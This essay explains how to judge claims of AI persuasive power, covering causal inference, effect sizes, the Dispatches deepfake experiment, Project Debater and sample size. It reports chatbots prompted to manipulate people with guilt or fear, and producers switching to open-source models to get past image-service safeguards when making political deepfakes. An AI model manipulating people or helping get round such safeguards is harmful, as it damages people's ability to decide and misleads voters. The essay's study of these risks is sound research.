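# Methodological Pitfalls in Demonstrations of AI Persuasive Power

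## What does it take to show that an AI persuaded someone?

AI persuasion happens when an AI system, now usually a chatbot built on a large language model, changes what a person believes or does. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) mentions welcome uses, such as talking people out of conspiracy theories and helping them quit smoking, and alarming ones, such as steering votes, recruiting for cults and swindling. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) note in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* that under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, the makers of the most capable models commit to assessing the risk of harmful manipulation.

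Tests of AI persuasion range from demonstrations staged for broadcast, like the experiment Channel 4 showed on British television, to controlled studies with thousands of participants. They produce similar claims, such as that the AI moved opinion by so many points or changed a certain share of minds, but the evidence behind those claims differs a lot. Judging it takes a few ideas from psychology and statistics, starting with what counts as persuasion.

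### Persuasion and manipulation

Most researchers in this field use "persuasion" as an umbrella term. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) defines it as influencing a person's beliefs or actions in a way the person can, at least in theory, resist. This excludes coercion, which uses a threat or an incentive too strong to refuse. The term covers both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion uses relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information, which damages the person's ability to decide. Deception, which means planting a false belief, is a special case of manipulation.

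Definitions of persuasion vary. Simon keeps the word for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as working without the person's full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as leaving people with beliefs they authentically endorse. Under any definition, the two are hard to separate in practice, as El-Sayed and colleagues admit. Their example is a fitness coach who cites the proven health benefits of exercise and shames the client's body in the same session.

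The number of people who change their minds does not show how much a chatbot manipulated them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine experiments that Google DeepMind ran with 10,101 people in Britain, the US and India. The researchers gave two chatbots a hidden goal. They told the first to pursue it with manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear, and told the second not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In conversations about public policy, an automated judge found manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies from the first chatbot and 8.8% of replies from the second. Yet the two did not differ detectably in the number of people whose views they changed.

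### The answer nobody can observe

Suppose Ana rates her support for a four-day school week at 30 out of 100, talks to a chatbot that argues for it, and then answers 44. Whether the chatbot persuaded her depends on what she would have answered at that same moment without the conversation. If she would have said 38, the chatbot's effect on her is 6 points, not 14. If she would have said 44 anyway, the effect is zero. No one can observe what she would have said without the conversation, because she did have it.

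The statistician Paul Holland named this difficulty the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference". Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, defined the effect of a treatment on one person as a difference between two potential answers, which in Ana's case is

Y(chatbot) − Y(control)

where Y(chatbot) is her answer after talking to the chatbot and Y(control) is her answer, at the same time, under whatever the alternative is. That unobserved answer is called the counterfactual. One of the two terms is always missing. The formula is also a reminder that an effect is always relative to an alternative: the same chatbot can have a large effect compared with silence and none at all compared with a good leaflet.

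A before-and-after comparison uses Ana's first answer in place of the one she would have given later without the chatbot. Holland showed that this works only if her answer without the chatbot doesn't depend on when she is asked, and being asked the first time doesn't affect her later answers. These conditions hold fairly well for light switches but not for opinions. Rating her view starts a person thinking about it, and she may also have read a briefing or heard other people in the room before she answers again. People who start at an extreme also often answer nearer the middle the next time by chance alone.

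The invented figures below list six people's answers as only an all-knowing observer could.

| Person | Before | Afterwards, following a neutral chat | Afterwards, following the persuasive chatbot | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 30 | 38 | 44 | 6 |
| Ben | 40 | 44 | 56 | 12 |
| Cara | 50 | 60 | 62 | 2 |
| Dev | 20 | 24 | 36 | 12 |
| Ella | 60 | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Finn | 40 | 46 | 56 | 10 |
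| Average | 40 | 47 | 54 | 7 |

If all six talk to the chatbot, their average rises 14 points, from 40 to 54. But it would have risen to 47 without the chatbot, so only 7 of those points come from the chatbot and the other 7 come from the occasion itself.

Random assignment lets researchers estimate the 7 without an all-knowing observer. They let chance decide which three people talk to the chatbot and which three have the neutral chat, then subtract the control group's average from the chatbot group's. Because the assignment doesn't depend on how stubborn people are or which way they were already drifting, the control group's average is a fair estimate of what the chatbot group would have said without the chatbot. The difference therefore estimates the chatbot's average effect, though not its effect on any one person.

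A fair draw can still give an inaccurate estimate. If the draw sends Ben, Cara and Finn to the chatbot, the groups average 58 and 44, and the estimate is 14. If it sends Ana, Dev and Ella instead, both groups average 50 and the chatbot seems to have no effect. Across the 20 ways to split six people into two groups of three, the estimate ranges from about −13 to +27 and averages exactly 7. With 600 people like these, 95% of the possible splits would give an estimate between about 5 and 9. Larger groups reduce the error due to chance, but they don't correct a before-and-after comparison, which would still give 14 with six million people.

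An experiment can show that a chatbot persuades people on average without showing that it persuaded Ana. The chatbot moved Ben by 12 points and Ella not at all, and Holland warned that when effects vary this much, the average may be irrelevant to any particular person.

### Reading the size of an effect

Most studies of AI persuasion report effects in percentage points, a term that covers two different quantities. One is a shift on a 0 to 100 scale. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) used such a scale to measure participants' agreement with political statements, and calculated the effect as the treatment group's average afterwards minus the control group's. Simon compares an average shift of around 10 points in a British experiment to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and walking out lukewarm about it, but still preferring white wine, which is a change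 in attitude without a change of sides. The other quantity is a difference between two shares. If 40% of one group sign a petition and 30% of the other do, the effect is also 10 points, but here it means ten more signatures per hundred people.

To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide the effect by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers are spread. Among the six invented people, the control answers have an SD of about 15, so an effect of 7 points is a little under half an SD. In a more divided public, with an SD of 28, the same 7 points would be a quarter of an SD. The same shift therefore looks bigger in a sample of like-minded people.

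Some papers report odds ratios, which can make results sound more dramatic than they are. The odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who didn't, and the ratio compares the odds in two groups, so 1 means no difference. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same persuasion result as an odds ratio of 1.48 and as 3.5 percentage points.

Any such estimate should come with a confidence interval, the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated a 95% interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true value. The usual check is whether the interval includes "no effect", which is 0 for a difference and 1 for an odds ratio, but both ends of the interval matter. An estimate of 7 points with an interval from 5 to 9 is informative. The same estimate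 with an interval from −6 to 20 is compatible with no effect and with an effect nearly three times the estimate, so it doesn't prove that the chatbot failed to persuade. Showing that an effect is negligible requires a narrow interval. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found no detectable persuasion when models discussed a topic without instructions to argue a side, and the interval ruled out the smallest effect that the researchers had declared interesting in advance.

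However, the interval accounts only for chance variation. It can be narrow but centered on the wrong number if the study had no control group or if participants did not mean what they said.

### What "60% of minds" would have to mean

In an invented example, the claim that "the chatbot changed 60% of minds" rests on a live event where 20 people each talked to a chatbot and 12 of them switched sides on the question.

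The claim has no comparison, and experiments by Akbulut and colleagues give a good idea of how much that matters. In their finance experiments, people divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among those who began on the opposite side from a chatbot prompted to manipulate them, 327 of 502 (65%) switched their majority holding. But 153 of 435 comparable people (35%) also switched after only reading static information cards. In the health experiments, where people chose between two food supplements, 271 of 492 (55%) switched with the chatbot and 234 of 505 (46%) with the cards. Compared with the cards, the chatbot's effect was 30 points in finance but only 9 in health, a difference that would be easy to miss from the chatbot's figures alone. The health effect still looks real, with an odds ratio of 1.42 and an interval from 1.11 to 1.82. Without manipulative instructions,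 only 41% switched with the chatbot on health, fewer than with the cards, but the interval for that odds ratio (0.62 to 1.02) includes 1, so the shortfall may be due to chance.

The result also depends on what counts as a changed mind and which people are included. The 65% refers to people who started out opposed. The 327 who switched were 29% of the roughly 1,150 people who talked to that chatbot about finance. "Switching" meant crossing the midpoint of the scale, so a move from 49 to 51 would count but a move from 5 to 45 would not. A gap of 30 points could also arise if the chatbot won over 40 people in a hundred and put off 10, so it does not show that exactly 30 were won over. Economists often convert such gaps into a "persuasion rate", which is meant to measure the share of people persuaded among those who were reached and not already convinced. *Identifying the effect of persuasion*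 (2023) shows that the commonly used version does not, in general, estimate the causal rate for any group of people.

The sample may also be too small or unrepresentative. Twelve out of 20 is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 39% to 78%, even before any comparison is made. People who volunteer for a show or arrive undecided may be easier to persuade than the public, and participants who work out the purpose of the evening may say they changed their minds just to be obliging.

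People may sincerely change their opinion and still not act on it. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) treats attitudes and behaviour as separate outcomes because, if effects on the two hardly correlate, findings about which techniques best shift opinions are a poor guide to which ones get people to act. The health experiments of Akbulut and colleagues give some support to this concern. The manipulation-prompted chatbot flipped more preferences than the cards did, but its participants were not detectably more likely to give up bonus money for a trial of their supplement (11%, against 10% of the card readers).

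Changes in opinion also fade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later.

A chatbot also has to get people into a conversation before it can persuade them. Simon regards getting someone's attention as the hard part and persuading them as the easy part. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimated that AI persuasion costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, against $100 for traditional campaigning, but still judged the threat to democracies small because campaigns had no easy way to get large numbers of voters talking to a chatbot. Models have since become stronger. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) found in two experiments with 19,145 people that leading models outperform standard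 campaign advertisements. That result applies to voters who are already talking to a chatbot and doesn't show how many ever will.

A made-up example shows how these links compound. Of 100 people who talk to the chatbot, 60 switch, but 35 would have switched after a neutral chat, which leaves 25. If a fifth of those were just being polite, 20 remain. If half of them would act on the new view, that leaves 10, and if 40% of those still hold it a month later, 4. If one voter in ten ever has such a conversation, the chatbot changes 4 voters in every 1,000. That is 0.4% of voters, compared with 60% of the people who talked to the chatbot, though it could still decide a close election.

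### Flaws that hide persuasion

Some estimates of AI's persuasive power may be too low. The information cards in the Google DeepMind experiments were one-sided, so the chatbot was being compared with other persuasive material. Its effect compared with no argument at all was probably larger than the figures above. Months of daily use could also have a larger effect than a single paid conversation.

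A weak research design can even get the direction of an effect wrong. For decades, psychologists and political scientists reported "backlash", in which people shown evidence against their views hold those views more strongly. Coppock (2021) argues in *Persuasion in Parallel*, based on many randomised experiments, that this finding rested on weak designs and that under better designs people move slightly towards the information.

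Automated tests, many of which use a second language model as the person to be persuaded, also tend to underestimate persuasive ability. Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and found that the rankings agreed only weakly. Seven different models came first, partly because some models decline manipulative tasks and a refusal scores zero, the same as a failed attempt. One test asked for a persuasive paragraph supporting a false claim. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored low because it corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it argued as asked, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

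## What did the televised and staged demonstrations find?

On 27 June 2024, a week before a British general election, Channel 4 broadcast *Can AI Steal Your Vote?*, an edition of its current-affairs series Dispatches. For two weeks, 25 voters had looked at campaign material without knowing that AI tools had made most of it. At the end, 23 of them voted for the party the programme had been pushing them towards. In 2018 and 2019, IBM's Project Debater system argued with champion debaters on stage, and the audience voted on the result.

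### The Dispatches experiment

According to the New Statesman, the testing took place in April with 25 participants from Southend-on-Sea, who all described themselves as undecided when it began. They belonged to 12 households. Kalel Productions, which made the programme, steered six households towards Labour and six towards the Conservatives.

Accounts of the cover story differ. In the New Statesman's version, the producers said they wanted reactions to "news and campaign material". In Lib Dem Voice's *Does AI really pose a risk to democracy?*, a viewer recalls that the producers promised content the parties had been working on but had not yet released. The second story would have made the material seem authentic, since someone who thinks a television company has obtained a party's unreleased announcements has less reason to doubt them than someone who scrolls past the same clip at home.

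The trade magazine Broadcast, which interviewed the executive producers, Nick Parnes and Martin Turner, gives the fullest description of the content. They built a social media app called Echo and gave it to all the participants. ChatGPT wrote most of the messages on it, and other AI tools supplied images and voices.

The households steered towards Labour saw deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people) of the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. In one he announced a £35 charge for GP appointments, and in another a minimum deposit of 20% for buying a home. They also heard a fake "hot mic" recording in which a reporter asked Sunak about selling the NHS to the US, and Sunak, back in his car, demanded to know who had leaked it. The other households saw deepfakes of the Labour leader, Keir Starmer, putting asylum seekers with children at the top of the housing list and announcing a 5% "social care"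 tax on people earning over £50,000. In their fake hot mic clip, Starmer told aides he would say whatever people wanted to hear, since it wouldn't matter once Labour was in power.

The producers wanted false but believable stories. They had to cut a deepfake of Sunak announcing national service for 18-year-olds because he later announced the policy himself.

The experiment ended with a mock election. Lib Dem Voice reports that participants had to choose between Labour and the Conservatives. This restriction matters a lot for people who began undecided. The producers then revealed the deception.

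The New Statesman reported this result as a possible AI success rate of up to 92% among floating voters. The percentage is correct (23 of 25), but calling it a success rate attributes every vote cast the intended way to AI, including those of any participants who would have voted that way without seeing a deepfake.

### Two groups pushed in opposite directions

The design was better than the headline figure suggests. No group saw neutral material, but the two groups could serve as each other's control if feeds were assigned to households at random. The natural comparison is then Labour's share of the vote in each group. None of the accounts gives the group sizes, so suppose 13 people were shown pro-Labour material and 12 were shown the other feed, and that one person in each group voted against their feed. Labour would have won 12 of 13 votes in the first group (92%) and 1 of 12 in the second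 (8%), a gap of 84 points.

That gap combines the effects of both feeds, so the average effect of one feed is half of it, or 42 points. With two parties on the ballot and two groups of about the same size, roughly half the participants would have voted the intended way even if the campaign had no effect. The 92% should therefore be compared with 50%, not zero, which also gives a difference of 42 points.

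Forty-two points would still be enormous, well above even the 30-point gap in the finance experiments of Akbulut and colleagues.

However, the calculation depends on random assignment, and no account of the programme reports any. Kalel's summary gives the six-and-six split without explaining how the company arrived at it. It also describes some of the content as "hyper-personalised", so the producers presumably knew something about the participants beforehand. If they also used that knowledge to choose the direction of each feed, for instance by giving the anti-Sunak feed to a household already worried about the NHS, the groups would have differed before anyone opened Echo. There is no evidence that they did this. Drawing six households at random would have removed the doubt, although with so few people the groups could still have differed by chance.

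### The power of AI or the power of a lie?

Even a fair draw would not have shown which part of the material worked. A voter who decides to vote Labour after hearing that the prime minister plans to charge £35 for a GP appointment is responding sensibly to what would be important news if it were true. In *ELECTION INTERFERENCE*, Rhodes and Cartwright, two podcast hosts who watched the programme, discussed how much a single claim seemed to matter. Cartwright's impression was that either the GP charge or the housing list had been enough to move about 80% of the participants. That is a guess based on an edited programme, but if it is roughly right, a leaflet making the same false claim might have worked just as well.

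Political experts also advised on the lies, according to TV Guide's listing for *Can AI Steal Your Vote?* The result therefore reflects both human judgement about what would hurt each party and the AI's output.

The lies were also harder to check than they would have been in public. One participant looked up a claim about Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, and found nothing to support it. In a real campaign he would probably have found a denial from the party and news reports about the fake.

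Researchers have to show the same falsehood to different people in different forms to separate the effect of deepfake technology from the effect of the lie itself. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025), in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, did this with two survey experiments in the autumn of 2020. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a nationally representative sample of 5,724 Americans saw a Facebook-like feed of real stories about the candidates in that year's Democratic primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about one candidate, Elizabeth Warren, presented as a deepfake video, a fake audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Others contained an ordinary attack advertisement or no fake news.

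The deepfake video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, compared with 44% for the fake audio and 42% for the fake text. The video made people feel more negative about Warren, but not detectably more than the fake audio, the fake text or the attack advertisement did.

This does not refute the Dispatches result, because Barari and colleagues tested a single invented scandal in one feed, using 2020 technology, whereas the Southend participants saw two weeks of tailored posts. AI may help a liar most by cheaply producing many posts and personalising them, and the 2020 study tested neither. Newer evidence does agree with that study on the narrower question of format. PsyPost reported on an experiment with invented stories about Irish politicians, in which homemade deepfakes could fool voters but were not clearly more effective than plain text.

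The second experiment by Barari and colleagues may help explain why the Southend fakes were so convincing. The same respondents tried to pick out the deepfakes in a feed of eight news videos. Only 21% identified a fake clip of Hillary Clinton making an unremarkable point about an opponent's tax plan, while 89% identified one of Donald Trump announcing his resignation. Fakes are harder to spot when their content is unremarkable, and a charge for GP appointments is closer to the tax plan than to the resignation.

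Partisanship also affected what people believed. In a real leaked recording, Barack Obama hinted at a post-election deal with the Russian president. Half of Republicans thought the recording was authentic, but only 20% of Democrats did. Parnes noticed something similar in Southend, where people responded to the fakes with "I knew it".

### Project Debater on stage

IBM's system, which predates today's chatbots, assembled its speeches from about 400 million newspaper articles and a stock of general arguments that people had written or edited. *An autonomous debating system* (Slonim, Bilu and colleagues, 2021) describes the debate format. Each side learns the motion 15 minutes in advance, then gives two speeches of up to four minutes each and a two-minute summary. The audience votes on the motion before and after the debate, and the side that gains more votes wins.

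The first public debates took place in San Francisco in June 2018. Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion, argued against subsidising space exploration, and Dan Zafrir argued against expanding telemedicine. News outlets disagreed on who had won. The Irish Times reported one win each. The Jerusalem Post's headline, *Israeli debate champs beat computer, just barely*, declared the humans the winners. Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans* later credited the machine with one win and a near tie.

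Part of the confusion arose because the audience had answered several questions. The audience preferred the humans' delivery but thought the machine had conveyed more information. The machine beat Zafrir on the change in the audience's position, the measure closest to persuasion, but the Jerusalem Post reported that "at least nine" people came over to the machine's side.

IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* also blurred the difference between informing an audience and persuading it. It cited a snap poll in which most of the audience said Project Debater had enriched their knowledge more than Ovadia had, although people can learn a lot from a speaker and still disagree. In the next paragraph it described a system that had argued convincingly enough "to persuade an audience to consider its position".

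The conditions were not neutral either. BBC's *IBM’s machine argues, pretty convincingly, with humans* reported that the motions came from a list of around 100 that IBM thought would produce a meaningful debate given the system's data. The Irish Times noted that many IBM employees were in the room. The human debaters may have been helped by their experience with the project, since both had already been working with it, according to Kelleher (2018), in *IBM’s Jeopardy-Winning AI Is Now Ready to Debate You*.

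At the larger event, in February 2019, just before IBM's Think conference, Project Debater debated Harish Natarajan, a former European champion and world finalist, in front of about 800 people. Project Debater argued that the government should subsidise preschools. The Jakarta Post's *IBM says AI debate loss is still a win* (2019) gives the votes for and against. The last row shows the remainder.

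| Audience view on subsidising preschools | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| For (Project Debater's side) | 79% | 62% |
| Against (Natarajan's side) | 13% | 30% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% |

Natarajan won the vote. Support fell by 17 points and opposition rose by 17, which reflects a single net shift toward opposition. VentureBeat (2019) misread these figures as 17% of the audience changing their minds in each direction, and described the vote as an apparent draw. The machine again did better on information, with almost 60% of the audience saying it had enriched their knowledge, against 20% for Natarajan, according to Synced (2019).

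Slonim and colleagues object that such votes disadvantage whichever side starts ahead. Project Debater had only 21% of the audience left to win over, while Natarajan had 87%. This explains why the machine had little to gain, but not why its side lost 17 points. A lopsided vote also tends to even out when people change their votes at random. If one person in ten on each side had done so, support would have dropped from 79% to about 72%. About one in four would have had to switch at random to produce the whole shift. Natarajan therefore probably did persuade people, though perhaps fewer than the vote suggests.

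The bigger problem is that everyone heard both speakers, so nobody knows how the audience would have voted after hearing Project Debater alone, or after hearing a human make the same case against Natarajan. A skilled human who started with 79% support might have lost 17 points too. The vote is therefore weak evidence that the machine was unpersuasive, and the Southend ballot is similarly weak evidence that AI is irresistible.

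It is also hard to generalise from the audience. People who attend a technology company's man-versus-machine debate probably care more than most about how the machine does, whether they want it to win or lose. Their votes are a poor guide to how the same speeches would affect parents who had never heard of Project Debater.

Slonim and colleagues acknowledged these weaknesses and ran a more careful test alongside the public debates. For 78 motions, paid reviewers rated opening speeches in random order without knowing who or what had produced them. Project Debater scored above every other automatic system and somewhat below the human experts. But the reviewers rated the speeches' quality, and a good speech doesn't necessarily change anyone's mind.

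The paper concluded that humans were still better at debating. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later found in preregistered experiments that newer systems were more persuasive in conversation than world championship debaters.

IBM dropped the contest format for an event in Cambridge in November 2019. Fortune (2019) reported that Project Debater helped two human teams argue over whether AI would do more harm than good. Because it helped both sides, no vote on the motion could have measured the system's persuasiveness.

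### What such programmes do well

The Dispatches programme is much better evidence of how easily someone can produce this kind of material. Turner had never done it before and made most of the content with publicly available tools. When the leading image services introduced safeguards against misuse partway through production, he switched to open-source models. The switch took half a day, and the results were slightly worse but good enough. He had professional help with the hot mic clips, which Kalel made with a specialist studio.

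The programme also recorded reactions that a rating scale could miss. Participants doubted the hot mic recordings more than the videos, but the producers thought the recordings had the stronger effect, because people felt they were overhearing something private. Turner recalled some participants saying after the reveal, "I know it's fake, but the anger is real", and adding that it would still affect their vote. These are anecdotes from the people who made the programme, but a controlled experiment could test whether a lie still affects attitudes after people stop believing it.

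Another participant said she would find it hard to believe anything she saw in future. In a larger study, Barari and colleagues found that respondents often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the footage showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. Deepfakes may therefore do some of their damage by giving people a reason to dismiss real recordings.

Kalel and Dispatches returned to the subject in October 2025 with a programme whose presenter told viewers at the end that she was AI-generated. Channel 4 called it a British television first. The programme demonstrated realism but did not measure whether the presenter had changed anyone's mind.

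## How much can a small sample show?

In the Dispatches experiment, 23 of the 25 people voted as the producers intended. This headline result is stronger evidence than such a small sample might suggest.

### Twenty-three out of 25

Suppose the campaign had no effect, and each participant was as likely to vote Labour as Conservative. The 25 votes would then behave like coin tosses, with 2²⁵, or about 33.6 million, equally likely outcomes. Exactly 23 votes go the intended way in 300 of these outcomes, exactly 24 do in another 25, and all 25 do in one. The chance of at least 23 votes going the intended way would therefore be 326 in 33.6 million, or about 1 in 100,000.

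The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 99%. If the true share were 74%, a result of 23 or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 99%, a result of 23 or fewer would be equally rare. The interval is wide, since it allows for anything from a quarter of such voters resisting the campaign to almost none, but 50% is far outside it.

Unlike coin flips, the 25 voters' choices may not have been independent, because the voters shared 12 households. The producers pushed everyone in a household in the same direction, so one persuaded person could help persuade another.

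British households tend to vote together. Carabat (2017), in *Live Together, Vote Together?*, used a survey covering every member of each household. Among people who chose between the Conservatives and Labour in 2015, 89% of couples voted the same way, as did 86% of parents and children, compared with about 50% expected by chance. Household members also tend to switch together, which matters more for an experiment about changing votes. *A missing level in the analyses of British voting behaviour* (2005) found very high agreement within households on changes of vote between the 1992 and 1997 elections.

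Statisticians correct for this with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of people per household, and the ICC (intraclass correlation) measures how similarly people in the same household vote, from 0 if their votes are unrelated to 1 if they always match. Dividing the number of people by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of people with unrelated votes who would provide as much information.

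In Southend, m was 25/12, or 2.08. Carabat's figures imply an ICC of between 0.7 and 0.8, which gives a design effect of about 1.8 and an effective sample of about 14. Undecided voters within a household may agree less often. On the EU referendum, a newer question for most people, Carabat found that 79% of couples and 71% of parents and children agreed, which implies an ICC nearer 0.5 and an effective sample of 16. The harshest correction treats each household as a single vote and counts it as a failure if anyone in it dissented.

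| How to count the result | Score | 95% interval | Odds of a useless campaign doing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 unrelated voters | 23 of 25 | 74% to 99% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Effective sample of 14 | 13 of 14 | 66% to 99.8% | 1 in 1,100 |
| 12 households, both dissenters in one | 11 of 12 | 62% to 99.8% | 1 in 300 |
| 12 households, dissenters in two | 10 of 12 | 52% to 98% | 1 in 50 |

Clustering costs the result a lot of its strength, but even the harshest count leaves chance as a poor explanation.

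Bias is a much better explanation. These odds assume a baseline of 50%, which would be too low if the producers had matched feeds to households' existing leanings. With a baseline of 80%, 25 unrelated voters would score 23 or better about one time in ten, instead of once in 100,000. No correction for household size changes the odds that much.

Recruiting more people would have narrowed the interval but left the baseline just as uncertain. If 2,300 of 2,500 voters had gone the intended way, the interval would have been about 91% to 93%.

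### When the effect is modest

Small samples cause the most serious problems when the effect is smaller. How serious depends on the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the truth due to chance. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its 95% interval excludes zero, which requires an estimate at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A study's power is the probability that it will get a significant result, given a true effect of a certain size.

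A common target is 80% power. Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, note that this requires a true effect of 2.8 standard errors. That is the 1.96 needed for significance plus a margin of 0.84, because an estimate falls more than 0.84 standard errors below the truth only one time in five. In a comparison of two groups of n people, the standard error is √(2/n), measured in SDs of the outcome. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives the number of people needed in each group:

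n = 2 × 2.8² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

If researchers split 25 unrelated people into a chatbot group of 13 and a control group of 12, the standard error is 0.40 SD, so they can reliably detect only effects of about 1.1 SD or larger. Conversations with chatbots rarely have effects anywhere near that large. In Kalla's (2026) *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, a single overtly persuasive conversation shifted attitudes by 0.36 SD. Detecting an effect of that size takes about 121 people per group.

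With only 25 people in total, a study would usually miss such an effect. The result could still reach significance by chance, but only if the estimate exceeded 1.96 × 0.40, or about 0.78 SD, which is more than double the true effect.

Gelman and Carlin's exaggeration ratio is the average factor by which a statistically significant result overstates the true effect. They also calculate how often a significant result points in the wrong direction, so that a chatbot that persuades people appears to dissuade them. Their method gives these figures for groups of 12 and 13.

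| True effect (SD) | People needed per group for 80% power | Chance of a significant result with 12 and 13 people | Average exaggeration when significant | Wrong direction when significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 13 | 78% | 1.1 times | almost never |
| 0.5 | 63 | 24% | 2.0 times | 0.3% |
| 0.36 | 121 | 15% | 2.7 times | 1% |
| 0.2 | 393 | 8% | 4.8 times | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 6% | 9.4 times | 24% |

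The Dispatches design tried to push two groups in opposite directions, and doubling the gap this way is as useful as having four times as many people. But if each feed moved people by 0.36 SD, the gap would be 0.72 SD, still short of the threshold.

Whether a sample is too small depends on the size of the effect being measured. Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 Americans in which the most attractive parents appeared more likely to have daughters. Girls made up 56% of their first-born children, compared with 48% for everyone else. The standard error was 3.3 points, so only a difference of more than 6.5 points could have been significant. Previous research suggested that any real difference would be well under 1 point. Even if the real difference were a full point, a significant result from that study would overstate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of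 the time.

These calculations require a true effect size, which nobody knows. *Do “underpowered” tests “exaggerate” population effects?* (2022) raises this objection, arguing that an estimate exaggerates only relative to what researchers already know on good evidence. Gelman and Carlin largely agree. They insist on taking the assumed effect from outside the study, because the study's own estimate may already be inflated. The figure of 0.36 SD is a reasonable guide to the effect of one chatbot conversation, but a weaker guide to the effect of two weeks of fabricated news, which might well be larger. If it is, a small study would exaggerate it less.

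### Which results reach the public

Exaggeration matters mainly because people don't see every study. Journals and researchers prefer significant results, so people tend to read the studies that overshot. If people saw every study, then with a true effect of 0.36 SD, the 85% of small studies that found nothing significant would balance the 15% that overshot, and the average would be about right.

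Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, checked for publication bias in seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Egger's test suggested that smaller studies reported systematically different effects from larger ones (p = 0.018), but a second method, which estimates how many studies are missing from one side of the spread, found none missing. Both methods are unreliable with so few studies. The researchers also dropped four papers because they could not get the necessary statistics, even after writing to the authors, and nobody knows which way those results would have moved the average.

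Television probably filters out weak results more heavily. A programme in which 14 of 25 people voted as intended would be hard to sell, and a production company doesn't have to announce an experiment before running it or report one that failed. Selection can also happen within an event. At IBM's first public debates, for example, the audience answered several questions, so the company and reporters could choose which result to put in the headline.

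Selective reporting does not easily explain 23 out of 25, however. If ten companies had each tried a useless campaign on an effective sample of 14 voters, the chance of at least one getting such a result would still be only about 1%. Selective reporting is a bigger worry for less extreme results. The best of ten useless campaigns, each tested on 25 unrelated people, would typically appear to persuade 16 of them.

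### Small samples inside large studies

A study can have thousands of participants and still test very few examples of the thing it makes a claim about. Project Debater's preschool debate had an audience of about 800 but tested one pair of speakers on one motion. Dispatches tested two campaigns, both made by the same team, and would have tested no more than two even with 25,000 voters.

The same problem arises in controlled studies that compare AI with people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) had relatively few human persuaders in its conversations about policy.

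| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Average per persuader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 1,108 | 8 |
| Laypeople selected by tournament | 87 | 993 | 11 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 18 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 25 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 51 |

If a single canvasser had held all 975 conversations, the study would have measured her ability very precisely and shown almost nothing about canvassers in general. With 19 canvassers the average is more informative, but it still depends on which 19 took part. Two sources of chance error add up:

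(standard error)² = τ²/19 + σ²/975

In this formula, τ is the SD of persuasive ability among canvassers, and σ is the SD of the outcome among people who talk to the same canvasser. More conversations shrink only the second term.

Suppose σ is 20 points on a 0 to 100 scale. If canvassers differ a lot, with a τ of 5 points, the standard error is 1.3 points, and the 975 conversations give about as much precision as 250 independent ones. Even a million conversations with the same 19 canvassers would leave the standard error at about 1.15 points. If τ is only 0.7 points, the standard error is 0.66 points, and the 975 conversations give about as much precision as 920 independent ones.

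Researchers can tell which case applies by using a model with random effects, which estimates τ from the data. The model gives each persuader an offset from the group's average, assumes that the offsets follow a bell curve, and estimates how wide the curve is. A wide curve makes the group's average less certain, because a different 19 canvassers would have had different offsets. Hackenburg and colleagues included random effects for persuaders. They also included them for persuadees, because 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations, and repeated conversations with one person can't be counted as if they were with different people.

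Which individuals the researchers recruited turned out to matter little, because the standard deviation between persuaders, pooled across the laypeople and debaters, was only 0.7 points. For the uncoached debaters, the estimate was zero. They may still have differed in skill, but the data could not distinguish those differences from noise, so the researchers cautiously used 0.7 instead.

Results for individual persuaders are much noisier. With σ at 20 points, an estimate of a layperson's effect from eight conversations has a standard error of about 7 points, so some people will seem very persuasive by luck. When Hackenburg and colleagues estimated each person's effect separately, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance alone would have produced about 16.

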